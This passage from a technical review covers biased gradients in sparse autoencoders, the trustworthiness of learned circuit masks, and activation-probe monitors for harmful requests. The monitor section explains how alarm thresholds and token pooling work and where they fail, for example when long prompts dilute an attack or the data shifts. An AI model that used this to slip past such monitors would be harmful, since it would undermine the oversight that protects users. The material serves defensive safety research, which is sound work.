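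Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) demonstrated this in *Sparse but Wrong*, using artificial data with 50 known, correlated features, of which 11 were active on average. An autoencoder limited to 5 active latents reached a mean squared error of 2.73 with mixed directions, while one with the correct directions and the same limit had an error of 4.88. They also proved that when L0 is too low, the correct directions are not even a local minimum. In a smaller test with a true L0 of 2, lowering the limit to 1.8 mixed the features even though training started from the correct solution.

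The cause is the reconstruction objective combined with too tight a limit on the number of active latents. It cannot be the gradient of a learned threshold, because these autoencoders used BatchTopK, which learns no thresholds by gradient descent. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch, enough for an average of k per input. The results also cast doubt on the usual practice of comparing autoencoders by reconstruction error at a given L0, since the correct autoencoder can have the higher error.

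Setting L0 too high also mixes features, but many latents stay correct, whereas setting it too low affected every latent. Autoencoders that started with an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 learned the correct features, but those that started at 2 and rose to 11 still had many incorrect ones. Both companies start with no sparsity penalty and increase it gradually, so L0 starts high and falls, which is the safer direction. For autoencoders that span several layers, McDougall and colleagues also start with a high L0 target and lower it over 50,000 steps.

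Learned thresholds may make the right L0 easier to find. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used Anthropic's recipe on the artificial data, L0 stayed near 11 over a wide range of λ. They then trained BatchTopK autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and tested them on more than 100 classification tasks, using only a few latents for each. Performance peaked at an L0 of around 200 in both models, whereas many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100. The L0 targets in Gemma Scope 2 range from 10 to 150, although the best value may differ for Gemma 3.

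### Collapse when the thresholds start to learn

In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders whose latents can be positive or negative, with a threshold on each side of zero. They tested three places in each of two language models. At one of these six places, SmolLM3-3B's residual stream (the running total that each layer adds to), 17 of 24 runs of the full-size autoencoder collapsed. In the worst case, the error was more than five times the error from always outputting the average activation.

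The program had kept the thresholds fixed for the first 80,000 of 450,000 steps, and the median collapse began eight steps after it let them change. All twelve new runs also collapsed, with the thresholds kept fixed for 0, 40,000 or 80,000 steps.

The timing suggests that the cause is threshold learning, but not a biased estimate of a step function's gradient. In this design, the thresholds get ordinary gradients from two terms that change smoothly with them. One is a penalty on how far each pre-activation exceeds its threshold, and the other is the error of an auxiliary reconstruction built from the same excess. The thresholds get no gradient from the main reconstruction error, which jumps when a latent switches on or off. Training can therefore move the thresholds in ways that improve the auxiliary reconstruction but worsen the main one.

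Initial thresholds and dead latents also affected whether runs collapsed. Among half-size autoencoders, 8 of 16 runs collapsed when the initial threshold was 0.001, and 8 of 8 when it was 1. No runs collapsed, including 48 full-length ones, when the program also reset a dead latent's thresholds each time it restarted the latent, although 4 of 16 shorter runs at full size got noticeably worse. The data mattered too, because the other five places were stable without resets.

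A low starting threshold can leave many latents dead. When sparse autoencoders were trained on the outputs of one layer of Pythia-1B, a starting threshold of 0.001 left 27% of latents dead, compared with 0.8% for a threshold of 0.1.

### Noise and the target for L0

In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, Baker and Li (2025) added random noise to each latent's pre-activation before applying the threshold, hoping this would lead the autoencoder to learn more general features. They trained autoencoders with 2,048 latents on a one-layer language model and penalised the squared relative distance of L0 from a target of 256. They then ran each trained autoencoder twice on the same tokens, with fresh noise each time. The overlap in the table is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one.

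| Noise (standard deviation) | L0, learned thresholds | Overlap, learned thresholds | Overlap, TopK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.607 | 122 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| 0.368 | 203 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| 0.223 | 331 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| 0.135 | 268 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| 0.050 | 270 | 0.71 | 0.29 |

Without noise, L0 settled at 269.5, already about 5% above the autoencoder's target. Baker and Li attribute the low values to noise pushing pre-activations below the threshold faster than the penalty can lower it. If so, the problem is training speed, and a less noisy gradient estimate might help.

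The objective could also favour fewer latents. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.607 adds roughly 0.37 to the squared error for each active latent, if its decoder vector has length 1. A latent then has to contribute more to be worth switching on, so the total loss may be lowest at an L0 below the target. This effect doesn't explain why L0 rose to 331 at a lower noise level. Baker and Li don't report the width of their window, which makes it harder to judge how accurate the gradient was.

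### One direction that dominates the data

Language models produce a few extremely large values, called massive activations, which can put most of a layer's variance along a single direction (about 97% in the middle layer of GPT-2). In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) therefore measured how much of the remaining variance an autoencoder leaves unexplained.

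With learned thresholds, the error was 16.3% at an L0 of 57. With thresholds that the program set from the data and recalibrated periodically, it was 14.0% at an L0 of 65. The second autoencoder's extra active latents probably gave it a small advantage. In Delisle and Tan's TopK autoencoders, doubling the number of active latents lowered this error by about 3.5 percentage points, so eight more would account for about 0.7 points of the 2.3-point gap.

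The rest of the gap could come from the gradient estimator, the starting thresholds or the length of training. Each run processed 82 million activations, which may have been too few for the learned version's thresholds to converge if it resembled DeepMind's recipe.

Changing the data had a larger effect than changing how the program set the thresholds. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction from the data before training and added it back afterwards, the error with learned thresholds fell from 16.3% to 12.0%, and L0 rose to 68. The same change lowered TopK's error only from 14.1% to 13.7%.

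A fixed window width may be part of the reason. Both companies rescale all activations by a single constant, and if one direction holds 97% of the variance, it mostly determines that constant. The other directions shrink to about a sixth of the scale they would have without it, so the same window is about six times as wide relative to them. In Qwen 2.5 7B, where one direction holds 99.9% of the variance, the factor is about 30, nearly as large as the ratio between the two companies' widths.

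Delisle and Tan found another problem, which is caused by the objective together with the data, not by learned thresholds. They ranked latents by how much the language model's loss rose when they removed each one, then checked whether the top 50 reappeared in autoencoders trained from other random starting points. In GPT-2, only 5.5% did with TopK and 17.5% with BatchTopK, compared with 100% for ReLU autoencoders with a penalty on activation size. Many combinations of latents can reconstruct the dominant direction equally well, and the TopK objective doesn't favor any one of them. Adding a penalty on activation size to TopK raised the share that reappeared from 6.4% to 94.9%, with less than a 1% change in L0 or reconstruction error.

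### What TopK and BatchTopK avoid and impose

TopK fixes the number of active latents on every input. BatchTopK lets some inputs use more latents than others, and after training it switches to a single threshold for all latents. Neither needs a window width or a sparsity penalty, and L0 stays close to the number the designer chose.

TopK autoencoders still have a discontinuity. A small change in the encoder can swap one latent for another, and the ordinary gradient leaves out the effect of that swap, just as it leaves out threshold crossings in the original JumpReLU recipe. Very small changes can be enough to cause a swap. In one of Baker and Li's TopK autoencoders, trained without noise, the median gap between the last activation kept and the first one dropped was 0.0001. Even the smallest noise they tested was about 500 times larger, which is why the overlap for TopK in the table is so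 low. Learned thresholds preserved more of the selection than TopK did, but they did not control the number of active latents, which TopK keeps fixed.

TopK also uses the same number of latents for a simple input as for a complicated one. BatchTopK lets the number vary between inputs but applies one threshold to every latent. Suppose spurious signals reach 0.5 in one latent and 1.5 in another, while genuine signals start at 0.8 and 2. Thresholds of 0.6 and 1.7 would separate the genuine signals from the spurious ones. A shared threshold of 0.6 would let through spurious signals in the second latent, and one of 1.7 would block genuine signals in the first.

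This may explain a difference that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found in Gemma 2 2B. JumpReLU autoencoders trained with Anthropic's recipe behaved similarly to BatchTopK autoencoders at low L0, but did much better on the classification tasks at high L0. In a BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to be active too often and others too rarely. A separate threshold for each latent can correct for that, but it doesn't help when L0 is too low overall, where both designs did poorly.

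## Can circuits found with learned on/off masks be trusted?

Learned masks can find small sets of nodes that reproduce a behaviour, but the model may not rely on those nodes in the same way. One reason is that the biased gradient can make the search miss smaller circuits. Even with a better gradient, several different circuits can fit equally well, and the training objective can favour a circuit that works differently from the model.

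Checking every combination of nodes for the smallest circuit that still performs a behaviour is impossible, because even 1,000 nodes have 2^1,000 subsets.

### Learning which nodes to keep

Gao and colleagues trained small language models on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero, hoping that this would make the circuits easier to read. They then wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. For each task, the search works as follows:

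1. Give every node a parameter between −1 and 1. The values start near 0.1, so nearly every node is on.
2. In the forward pass, leave a node on if its parameter is above 0. Otherwise fix its output at its average over the pretraining data, which is called mean ablation.
3. Add a small penalty for each active node to the task loss.
4. In the backward pass, replace the step function's derivative with the slope of a sigmoid, which Gao and colleagues call a "biased gradient approximation".
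5. Update the parameters, move any that left the range back to −1 or 1, and repeat.
6. After training, search for the number of nodes that just meets a target loss of 0.15. This loss corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

The number of nodes from step 6 sometimes differs greatly from the number active at the end of training. The results also depend heavily on settings such as the learning rate and penalty size, so Gao and colleagues ran the search 256 times for each combination of model and task. The resulting circuits had about 16 times fewer connections in the weight-sparse models than in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss.

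### Why one ranking is not enough

Attribution is a simpler method that ranks all the nodes once and keeps the highest. Each node's score estimates the effect of removing it by multiplying the gradient of the loss with respect to the node's activation by the difference between that activation and its average.

The mask's gradient contains the same product. The surrogate multiplies it by the sigmoid's slope, which varies little for parameters between −1 and 1. At a temperature of 1, where Gao and colleagues start tuning, the slope is 0.25 at a parameter of 0 and 0.20 at −1 or 1. Learning a mask is therefore close to recalculating the attribution scores after every change to the circuit.

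Recalculating matters when nodes can replace each other. Suppose nodes A and B do the same job, and the task loss is (1 − A)(1 − B), where A and B are their gate values between 0 and 1. The loss is 0 if either node is fully on and 1 if both are off. In the full model both gates are 1, so the slope of the loss with respect to each gate is 0. Attribution therefore gives both nodes a score of 0, even though removing both raises the loss to 1.

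Suppose a mask starts with parameters of 0.11 for A and 0.10 for B, and each active node carries a penalty of 0.1. The penalty lowers both parameters until B switches off. The slope for A is then −1, which outweighs the penalty, so A stays on. No circuit is better than A alone, although B alone would be just as good.

In the comparison by Gao and colleagues, learned masks found much smaller circuits than attribution did at every target loss.

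### Soft gates and rounding

Another approach trains gates that can take values between 0 and 1, then rounds them. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, put a gate on each connection (edge) between components instead of on each node. They run the model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted one, such as the same sentence with a different name. An edge with gate z then carries

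z · (normal activation) + (1 − z) · (corrupted activation).

Bhaskar and colleagues use hard-concrete gates, which stretch and clip a random number as described earlier. Here the stretched range is −0.1 to 1.1, so a draw of 0.95 becomes 1.04 and clips to 1. Low draws clip to 0 in the same way, so each gate has some probability of being exactly 0. That probability changes smoothly with the gate's learned parameter, so the expected number of open gates has an ordinary gradient and can be penalised directly, which is called L0 regularisation. During training, they raise the target for the share of closed gates and adjust the strength of the penalty to match.

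Rounding the gates can change what the circuit computes. Suppose two edges into a unit carry 2 and 4, their corrupted values are 0, and their gates end training at 0.6 and 0.4. The unit receives 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.8. In the final circuit, the gates round to 1 and 0, so the unit receives 2. If its threshold is 2.5, rounding turns it off. If both edges had carried 3, the unit would have received 3 before and after rounding.

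Bhaskar and colleagues choose the rounding threshold so that the share of gates rounded to 1 equals the average gate value. The threshold usually falls between 0.2 and 0.8. A hard mask avoids the mismatch between the gate values used in training and their rounded values because its forward pass already uses 0 or 1, but its backward pass needs a surrogate gradient.

Bhaskar and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 Small, using sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. They used KL divergence to measure how much each circuit's output differed from the full model's. With 200 examples and 96.6% of edges removed, it was 0.25 for the gates, 0.92 for a greedy search that removes edges one at a time, and 3.47 for attribution. Attribution took 21 seconds, the gates 46 minutes and the greedy search over five hours. The gates also recovered the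 exact circuits of two tiny transformers that a compiler had built from known programs.

Gao and colleagues also tried pruning with hard-concrete gates, but could not get better results than with their hard masks. The two projects used different models and removed different parts of them, so the results don't show which gradient is better in general.

### A replication that questions the circuits

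In 2026, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme repeated the work of Gao and colleagues on models trained on simple stories. Weight-sparse models again had smaller circuits than ordinary ones on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third, and the circuits looked interpretable. But further tests suggested that they misrepresented how the models worked:

- **A nonsense task.** The researcher searched for a circuit that outputs "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. About 30 nodes achieved over 95% accuracy, although the model had no reason to have learned this rule. The ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10.
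- **Missing attention.** In the original model, an attention head picked out the name in the sentence. The pruned circuit spread its attention evenly over all the words and relied on nodes that responded only to names.
- **Changed roles.** One node identified questions in the pruned circuit but not in the original model.
- **New prompts.** A model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. The prompts used for pruning always named a man and a woman, so a circuit could also read the second name and choose the opposite. When both people had the same gender, the original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 met the target loss, but many of their circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near 0.

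Part of the problem is layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. Removing nodes shrinks the activations, so normalisation amplifies those that remain, and a few nodes can have the effect of many. Fixing the scale at its value in the full model led to much larger circuits. On the new prompts, this improved the circuits from the larger of two models but worsened those from the smaller one.

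The replication replaced removed nodes with zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used average values. Using zero gave smaller circuits, but the researcher later thought that averages might have given more faithful ones, so the tests may overstate the problem in the original work.

Earlier studies had found masks that make networks with random weights perform well on vision tasks. One reader replied that a large random network can contain something useful by chance, but that this doesn't make circuits in trained networks meaningless. Another reader, who had seen similar failures elsewhere, suggested that the effects of removed nodes can cancel out. If two nodes would have changed the output by +3 and −3, removing both leaves the output correct, but removing only one does not. The reader proposed testing a circuit by removing random or deliberately difficult subsets of the nodes outside it. If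 those nodes are irrelevant, the circuit should work whichever of them are missing.

### Circuits in a vision transformer

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) applied the method to an image classifier with 74,160 nodes. For each of 100 classes, such as American alligator, Zhang searched for a small set of nodes that reproduced the model's decision about whether an image belonged to that class.

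The nonsense-task problem appeared here too. Circuits trained to label images of one class as another, unrelated class reached 92.9% accuracy on new images, using 19% of the nodes. With random labels, accuracy was only 52.5%. Zhang therefore trained the main circuits to match the model's own decisions instead of the correct labels, and prevented layer normalisation from amplifying the remaining nodes.

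The resulting circuits agreed with the model on about 90% of test images, compared with at most 68% for random circuits of the same size. But the average circuit contained about 11,000 nodes, 15% of the total, which is far too many to interpret one by one as Gao and colleagues did with their 12-node circuit.

A separate test gave better evidence that the circuits matter. Zhang removed 70% of the model's weights, then restored only those inside one class's circuit. This undid 93% of the damage, measured by the probability the model gave to the right class. Restoring the same number of weights in other classes' circuits or among random nodes undid at most 42%.

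These circuits came from the model before any weights were removed. Zhang also compared them with circuits from models that had lost 70% or 90% of their weights and then been retrained. The circuits in those pruned models were slightly larger, whereas circuits were much smaller in models that Gao and colleagues trained to be sparse from the start. Without the limit on layer normalisation, the pruned models' circuits could look smaller than the unpruned model's.

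### A search that misses smaller circuits

Gao and colleagues often had to delete nodes by hand because the search kept some that had almost no effect on the loss. The biased gradient may be one cause. For example, with the earlier loss of (h − 0.45)², a node that should be off would keep flipping on and off, so chance partly determines whether the final circuit includes it.

Even an unbiased gradient would miss some smaller circuits. Suppose nodes A and B can do a task together, and so can C, D and E. If C, D and E are on and A and B are off, switching on just A or just B doesn't help, so training keeps the larger circuit. Switching to the smaller one would require changing several nodes at once.

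Zhang's results show that a search can miss much smaller circuits. Doubling the penalty for each node and retraining the mask produced circuits for the original model that matched its decisions as well as circuits trimmed from the first mask did, but with 7.3 percentage points fewer nodes. That difference is about half the size of a typical circuit. Trimming removes the lowest-ranked nodes, as in the last step of Gao and colleagues' method, but the ranking came from training a larger circuit. Gao and colleagues also tune the penalty for every task, which should make this problem less severe in their work.

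Even the order of the training images affected the search. Showing all the images of a class before the others produced circuits with 11.9% of the nodes, compared with 15.6% when the order was shuffled, but the smaller circuits were less faithful to the model.

### Several circuits that fit equally well

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls a model's circuits non-unique if two different circuits both perform within a chosen tolerance of the full model. It measures the overlap between circuits by dividing the number of edges they share by the number that appear in at least one of them.

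Bhaskar and colleagues ran their search from 12 random starting points on each of three tasks. The circuits were similar in size and faithfulness, but the overlap between pairs was usually only 0.5 to 0.7.

Some of the variation remains even when the starting point is the same. Zhang found that two identical runs differed on about 3% of node decisions, because calculations on graphics processors are not exactly repeatable. Most nodes are off in both runs, so a difference of 3%, or about 2,200 of 74,160 nodes, is a fifth of the size of a typical circuit. This implies an overlap of about 0.8. In another comparison, two searches that used the same image order had an overlap of 0.65. Their circuits agreed in size, so Zhang compares circuit sizes between models but not which nodes the circuits contain.

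Different circuits could mean that the model has two ways to do the task, or that it uses one and the other works only after pruning. Removing a circuit from the full model helps to distinguish these cases, because the model should still do the task if it has a complete backup. When Gao and colleagues removed their circuits, performance fell sharply, so the rest of the network could not fully replace them.

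### An objective that rewards the wrong circuit

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) describes a case in which the wrong circuit scores better than the right one. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing that input. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent can also contribute to the outputs of later layers. Researchers read circuits from the connections between latents.

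The example is a network with two layers and four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1. The first layer computes whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and the second computes whether both are true. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly for all 16 possible inputs, but none of its second-layer latents were ever active. Instead, eight first-layer latents acted as a lookup table and produced the final answer directly. An ordinary transcoder, whose latents can contribute only to their own layer, recovered both steps.

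Training favours the shortcut because the penalty discourages active latents but adds little for writing to another layer. Some versions also penalise the length of a latent's output vector, measured across all layers. One latent that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers then receives a penalty of √2, about 1.4, while two separate latents would receive a total of 2. A more accurate gradient would only help training find the shortcut.

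Some evidence suggests that this happens in language models. In an online write-up of the same work, a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the cross-layer circuits' contribution to the output came from the first two layers. But nobody knows the true circuits of these models, so the cross-layer version could sometimes be right.

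### How to tell these problems apart

If the right circuit is known, comparing its score on the training objective with the score of the circuit the search found can identify the problem:

| Result | Likely problem |
| --- | --- |
| The right circuit scores better | The search missed it |
| Both score about the same | The data don't distinguish them |
| The right circuit scores worse | The objective favours the wrong circuit |

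In the pronoun example, circuits that read either name could meet the target loss, so the prompts did not distinguish between them. Adding sentences about two people of the same gender would distinguish them. For the cross-layer transcoder, more training on the same objective would not help.

The right circuit in a large model is usually unknown, so researchers need indirect tests. One test is to rerun the search with other settings. If this finds a smaller circuit with the same loss, the first search was poor, although failing to find one doesn't prove that the first circuit was the smallest. Rerunning the search with no changes shows how much the circuits vary by chance, which gives a baseline for comparing different starting points.

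A nonsense task tests whether the search is too flexible. If the search can build a circuit for a rule the model never learned, a circuit's good performance on a real task is weaker evidence that the model works the same way as the circuit. The result also depends on what replaces the removed nodes. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) found smaller circuits with lower loss by changing the replacement, but a smaller circuit is not necessarily closer to the model's own computation. Causal scrubbing, a stricter test, replaces each supposedly irrelevant node with its value on another input instead of its average. Gao and colleagues found this test much harder to pass and acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful by its standard.

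uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the inputs on which published circuits differ most from the full model. Two of the three circuits they tested failed, including one for the name task that Bhaskar and colleagues used. Good average performance had hidden these failures.

Two circuits can also produce the same output for every input and still work differently, just as repeated addition and long multiplication give the same product. Detecting this requires changing something inside the model. Bhaskar and colleagues removed each edge of a circuit from both the circuit and the full model, and found that every edge important to the model was also important to the circuit. This test covers only edges the search kept, so it can't reveal a missing step. A more direct test for a suspected shortcut is to block what one layer passes to the next. In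 the two-layer example, this breaks the original network, although the cross-layer circuit shows no such connection.

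## What do these biases mean for monitors that act above a threshold?

These biases hardly affect a standard probe, because its developer sets the threshold after training, without using a gradient. But if a monitor takes a sparse autoencoder's latents as input, the autoencoder's errors carry over to the monitor, and changing the threshold cannot undo them. Even then, a change in the kind of text being monitored will probably reduce accuracy far more than a biased gradient.

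### Which monitors inherit the bias?

Estimator bias affects a monitor if a step function stood between the loss and some parameter during training. Ordinary probes are trained without one. Kramár and colleagues use a smooth loss to train probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, also use a smooth loss to train probes that detect conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm.

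Probes on autoencoder latents are also trained with their own smooth loss. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fits such a probe using 900 harmful and 900 harmless prompts, then sets the alarm level so that the probe flags at most 5% of the harmless validation prompts. But the probe's inputs come from the autoencoder's encoder, so if the autoencoder learned its thresholds with a kernel estimator, any error in a threshold or an encoder direction carries into the probe.

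You can't tell from the name of the activation function whether this happened. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, trained an autoencoder for GPT-4o with TopK, keeping 64 latents per token. For monitoring, they replaced TopK with JumpReLU and gave every latent the same threshold, which they set without a gradient by choosing the value that kept 64 latents active on average.

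A monitor that chooses its inputs with learned on/off gates would inherit the surrogate's bias, as the circuits in the previous section did. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) instead selects a few inputs by penalizing the size of the probe's weights, which sets most of them to exactly zero without a step function.

### Setting the alarm level

Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 2 for harmful cases and 0 for harmless ones. Raising the alarm level reduces false alarms and increases misses:

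| Alarm level | Harmful cases missed | Harmless cases flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 1.1 | 18.4% | 13.6% |
| 1.645 | 36.1% | 5.0% |
| 2.15 | 56.0% | 1.6% |
| 2.33 | 62.9% | 1.0% |

The best level depends on the cost of each error. If the two rates matter equally, it is 1.0, where their sum is lowest. Kramár and colleagues give a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity. With weights of 50 and 5, the best level in the example is 2.15, where the density of harmful scores is ten times that of harmless ones. (Their actual probes separate short attacks from ordinary prompts much better than this.)

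A program can find the best threshold for a held-out dataset exactly. It sorts the examples by score, then calculates the loss at one threshold in each gap between neighbouring scores, one below the lowest score and one above the highest. With 1,000 examples there are at most 1,001 thresholds to try, since moving the threshold within a gap changes no decisions.

The threshold is also easy to change later. In *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), a software library for running probes on live models, the probe returns a number and the library compares it with a separate threshold setting to decide whether to stop the model's output, so the setting can be changed without retraining the probe.

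Gradient descent on the alarm level would gain nothing over the sweep, and it would fail with the wrong estimator. If there are as many harmful examples as harmless ones and the weights are 50 and 5, the deterministic straight-through rule would raise the level until the monitor flags nothing, as in the earlier flagging example. If the weights are equal, the rule's average gradient is zero everywhere, so the level stays where it started.

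A kernel estimator would work much better. With a window 0.4 wide, the alarm level would settle about 0.015 too high, which would raise misses from 56.0% to 56.6%. The bias is smaller than in the one-latent autoencoder because crossing the alarm level changes the loss by a fixed amount, so the only error comes from the curvature of the two densities.

Sampling error is often a bigger problem for the sweep. With 100 harmful validation examples, a measured miss rate of 16% has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is more than the miss rate changes when the level is raised from 1.0 to 1.1. For rare kinds of misbehaviour, there may be only a handful of examples. A team can still set the level for 5% false alarms, because measuring that rate requires only harmless examples, but it won't know how many harmful cases the monitor misses.

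Harmless examples can also help train such a probe. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam, using 1 to 10 spam emails. Adding 1,750 legitimate emails, instead of only as many as there were spam emails, raised the share of spam caught at a 1% false alarm rate by an average of 9.3 percentage points for the five best probes. When they tested the same probes on text messages, the extra legitimate emails lowered the share caught by 3.1 points.

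### Combining scores from many tokens

A probe produces a score for each token, but the alarm needs one number for the whole text. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens that score 0, except for a run of ten that score 3 because they contain an attack. A second prompt is harmless but has one stray token that scores 6. With an alarm level of 2, three ways of combining the scores give different results:

| Combined score | Attack | Stray token | Result |
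| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean of all tokens | 0.3 | 0.06 | Misses the attack |
| Maximum | 3 | 6 | Flags both |
| Highest mean of any ten consecutive tokens | 3 | 0.6 | Flags only the attack |

Longer prompts make both errors worse. The same attack has even less effect on the mean, while more harmless tokens could push the maximum above the alarm level. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores that high, a 100-token prompt sets off the alarm about 0.1% of the time, but a 900,000-token prompt almost always does.

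Kramár and colleagues found this pattern in probes trained on short prompts and tested on very long ones. An attention probe averages token scores using learned weights. Their chosen design computes this average within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
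| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention, maximum of rolling means | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Taking a maximum does not create the kind of bias that a step function does. When one token overtakes another as the highest, their scores are equal, so the combined score doesn't jump. Ordinary backpropagation through the highest-scoring token therefore leaves out no part of the gradient.

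A different problem arises if the developer trains a probe with one rule and runs it with another, a mismatch like the one from rounding soft gates. When Kramár and colleagues trained a probe with attention and then switched to adding up the maximum from each of several attention heads, it flagged 44.0% of long harmless prompts. A probe that also used the maximum in training flagged 7.8%.

Taking the maximum over tokens is not always better than averaging. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B to judge the stakes of synthetic conversations, then tested them on six other datasets. The probes that averaged over all tokens did best, probably because judging the stakes usually takes the whole conversation. Probes that used the maximum, or the highest mean over 40 tokens, nearly matched them on one set of medical dialogues, where a few specific words may have been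 enough to reveal the stakes.

McKenzie and colleagues report two measures without settling on one alarm level. The first is the AUC, which is the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, and the second is the share of high-stakes cases caught at a 1% false-alarm rate. Their best probes had an average AUC above 0.91 but caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at that rate. The best language-model monitor caught 55%. The worked example is similar, with an AUC of 0.92 and 37% caught, so a monitor can have a high AUC and still miss many cases at a strict alarm level.

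### What a new alarm level cannot repair

Moving the alarm level can correct an error that shifts all the scores by the same amount. If new data raise the mean score from 0 to 1 for harmless cases and from 2 to 3 for harmful ones, a level of 1.0 flags half the harmless cases. Raising the level to 2.0 restores the original error rates of 15.9%. But if only the harmful mean changes, from 2 to 1, the scores overlap more. A level of 1.0 then misses half the harmful cases, and lowering it to 0.5 makes both error rates 30.9%.

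A wrong direction also increases the overlap between the two groups' scores. Suppose the example's probe uses the direction that separates the groups best, and the activations vary equally in every direction. Turning the probe by 30 degrees reduces the distance between the mean scores from 2 to 1.73. At a 1% false alarm rate, it then catches 28% of harmful cases instead of 37%. A latent whose encoder learned the wrong direction under a biased gradient could miss more harmful cases in the same way, and changing the alarm level would not recover them without causing more false alarms.

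*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) provides some evidence that moderate errors in direction do less harm than this. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and ran the probes unchanged on fine-tuned versions of those models. Fine-tuning had rotated the direction between safe and unsafe prompts by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on prompts from the same benchmark. In the models trained on another model's reasoning, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the 82% to 86% that rotation alone would predict. These rotations came from fine-tuning, so they don't show how far a biased gradient turns an encoder.

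A latent's threshold can remove information. Suppose the example's score is the pre-activation of a latent with a threshold of 2.5. The latent outputs 0 for 69% of harmful cases and 99.4% of harmless ones, and no alarm level can separate cases with the same output. A monitor using this latent alone can therefore catch at most 31% of harmful cases without flagging everything. If it used the pre-activation instead, it could catch 64% of harmful cases while flagging 5% of harmless ones.

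An exact gradient would not prevent this loss, because the autoencoder is trained for sparse reconstruction, not for detecting harm. The remedy is to use the pre-activations or the model's own activations. Tillman and Mossing tried probing the pre-activations for this reason. When they took each latent's maximum over all tokens, the pre-activations and the thresholded latents worked equally well.

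Taking the maximum over tokens may explain why thresholding did so little harm, because a signal that falls below the threshold at one token can still pass it at another. If a harmful text has ten tokens and each independently has a 31% chance of activating the latent, at least one does so 97.5% of the time, compared with 6% for a harmless text of the same length. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real benefit would be smaller.

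### Latents and plain probes as detectors

Comparisons of the two kinds of monitor give mixed results. Tillman and Mossing tested them on violence, harassment, wrong answers and film reviews, and found that probes on latents did better than probes on raw activations. When more computation was available, they preferred to prompt GPT-4o with a question about the text and then probe its activations.

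Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader comparison on 113 yes/no classification datasets. For Gemma 2 9B, they used JumpReLU autoencoders and trained probes on the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes. They then picked the method with the best validation score for each dataset, once with the autoencoder probes among the options and once without them.

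The autoencoder probes scored best on validation in 14 of the 113 datasets, but including them slightly lowered the average test score. They also didn't help meaningfully when training examples were few, one class was rare or some labels were wrong. On eight datasets where the test text differed from the training text, for example by being in another language, the autoencoder probes often did worse than plain logistic regression.

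Unlike the other project, Kantamneni and colleagues mainly probed the last token, so they did not benefit from taking a maximum over the text. In a separate test with many tokens, improved plain probes did about as well as latents, which had looked promising at first.

Some of the autoencoder probes relied on irrelevant latents. For the task of detecting the phrase "living room" in a sentence, the eight latents that differed most included one for objects used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the latent that a language model judged most relevant raised the AUC on shifted text by 0.024 for this task and 0.052 for another.

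The estimator is probably not the main reason for the weak results. Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced their core findings on Llama 3.1 8B with TopK autoencoders, which have no learned thresholds. They also found that autoencoders with more active latents made better detectors, while the total number of latents mattered little. Tyagi and Heimersheim likewise got better results from an autoencoder with an L0 of 408 than from one with an L0 of 259 and 16 times as many latents. Less zeroing or less mixing of features could explain this.

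None of these experiments isolates the bias of the threshold's gradient. That would require training the same autoencoder with two estimators, matching L0, and comparing the resulting monitors at the same false-alarm rate.

### Shifts in the data

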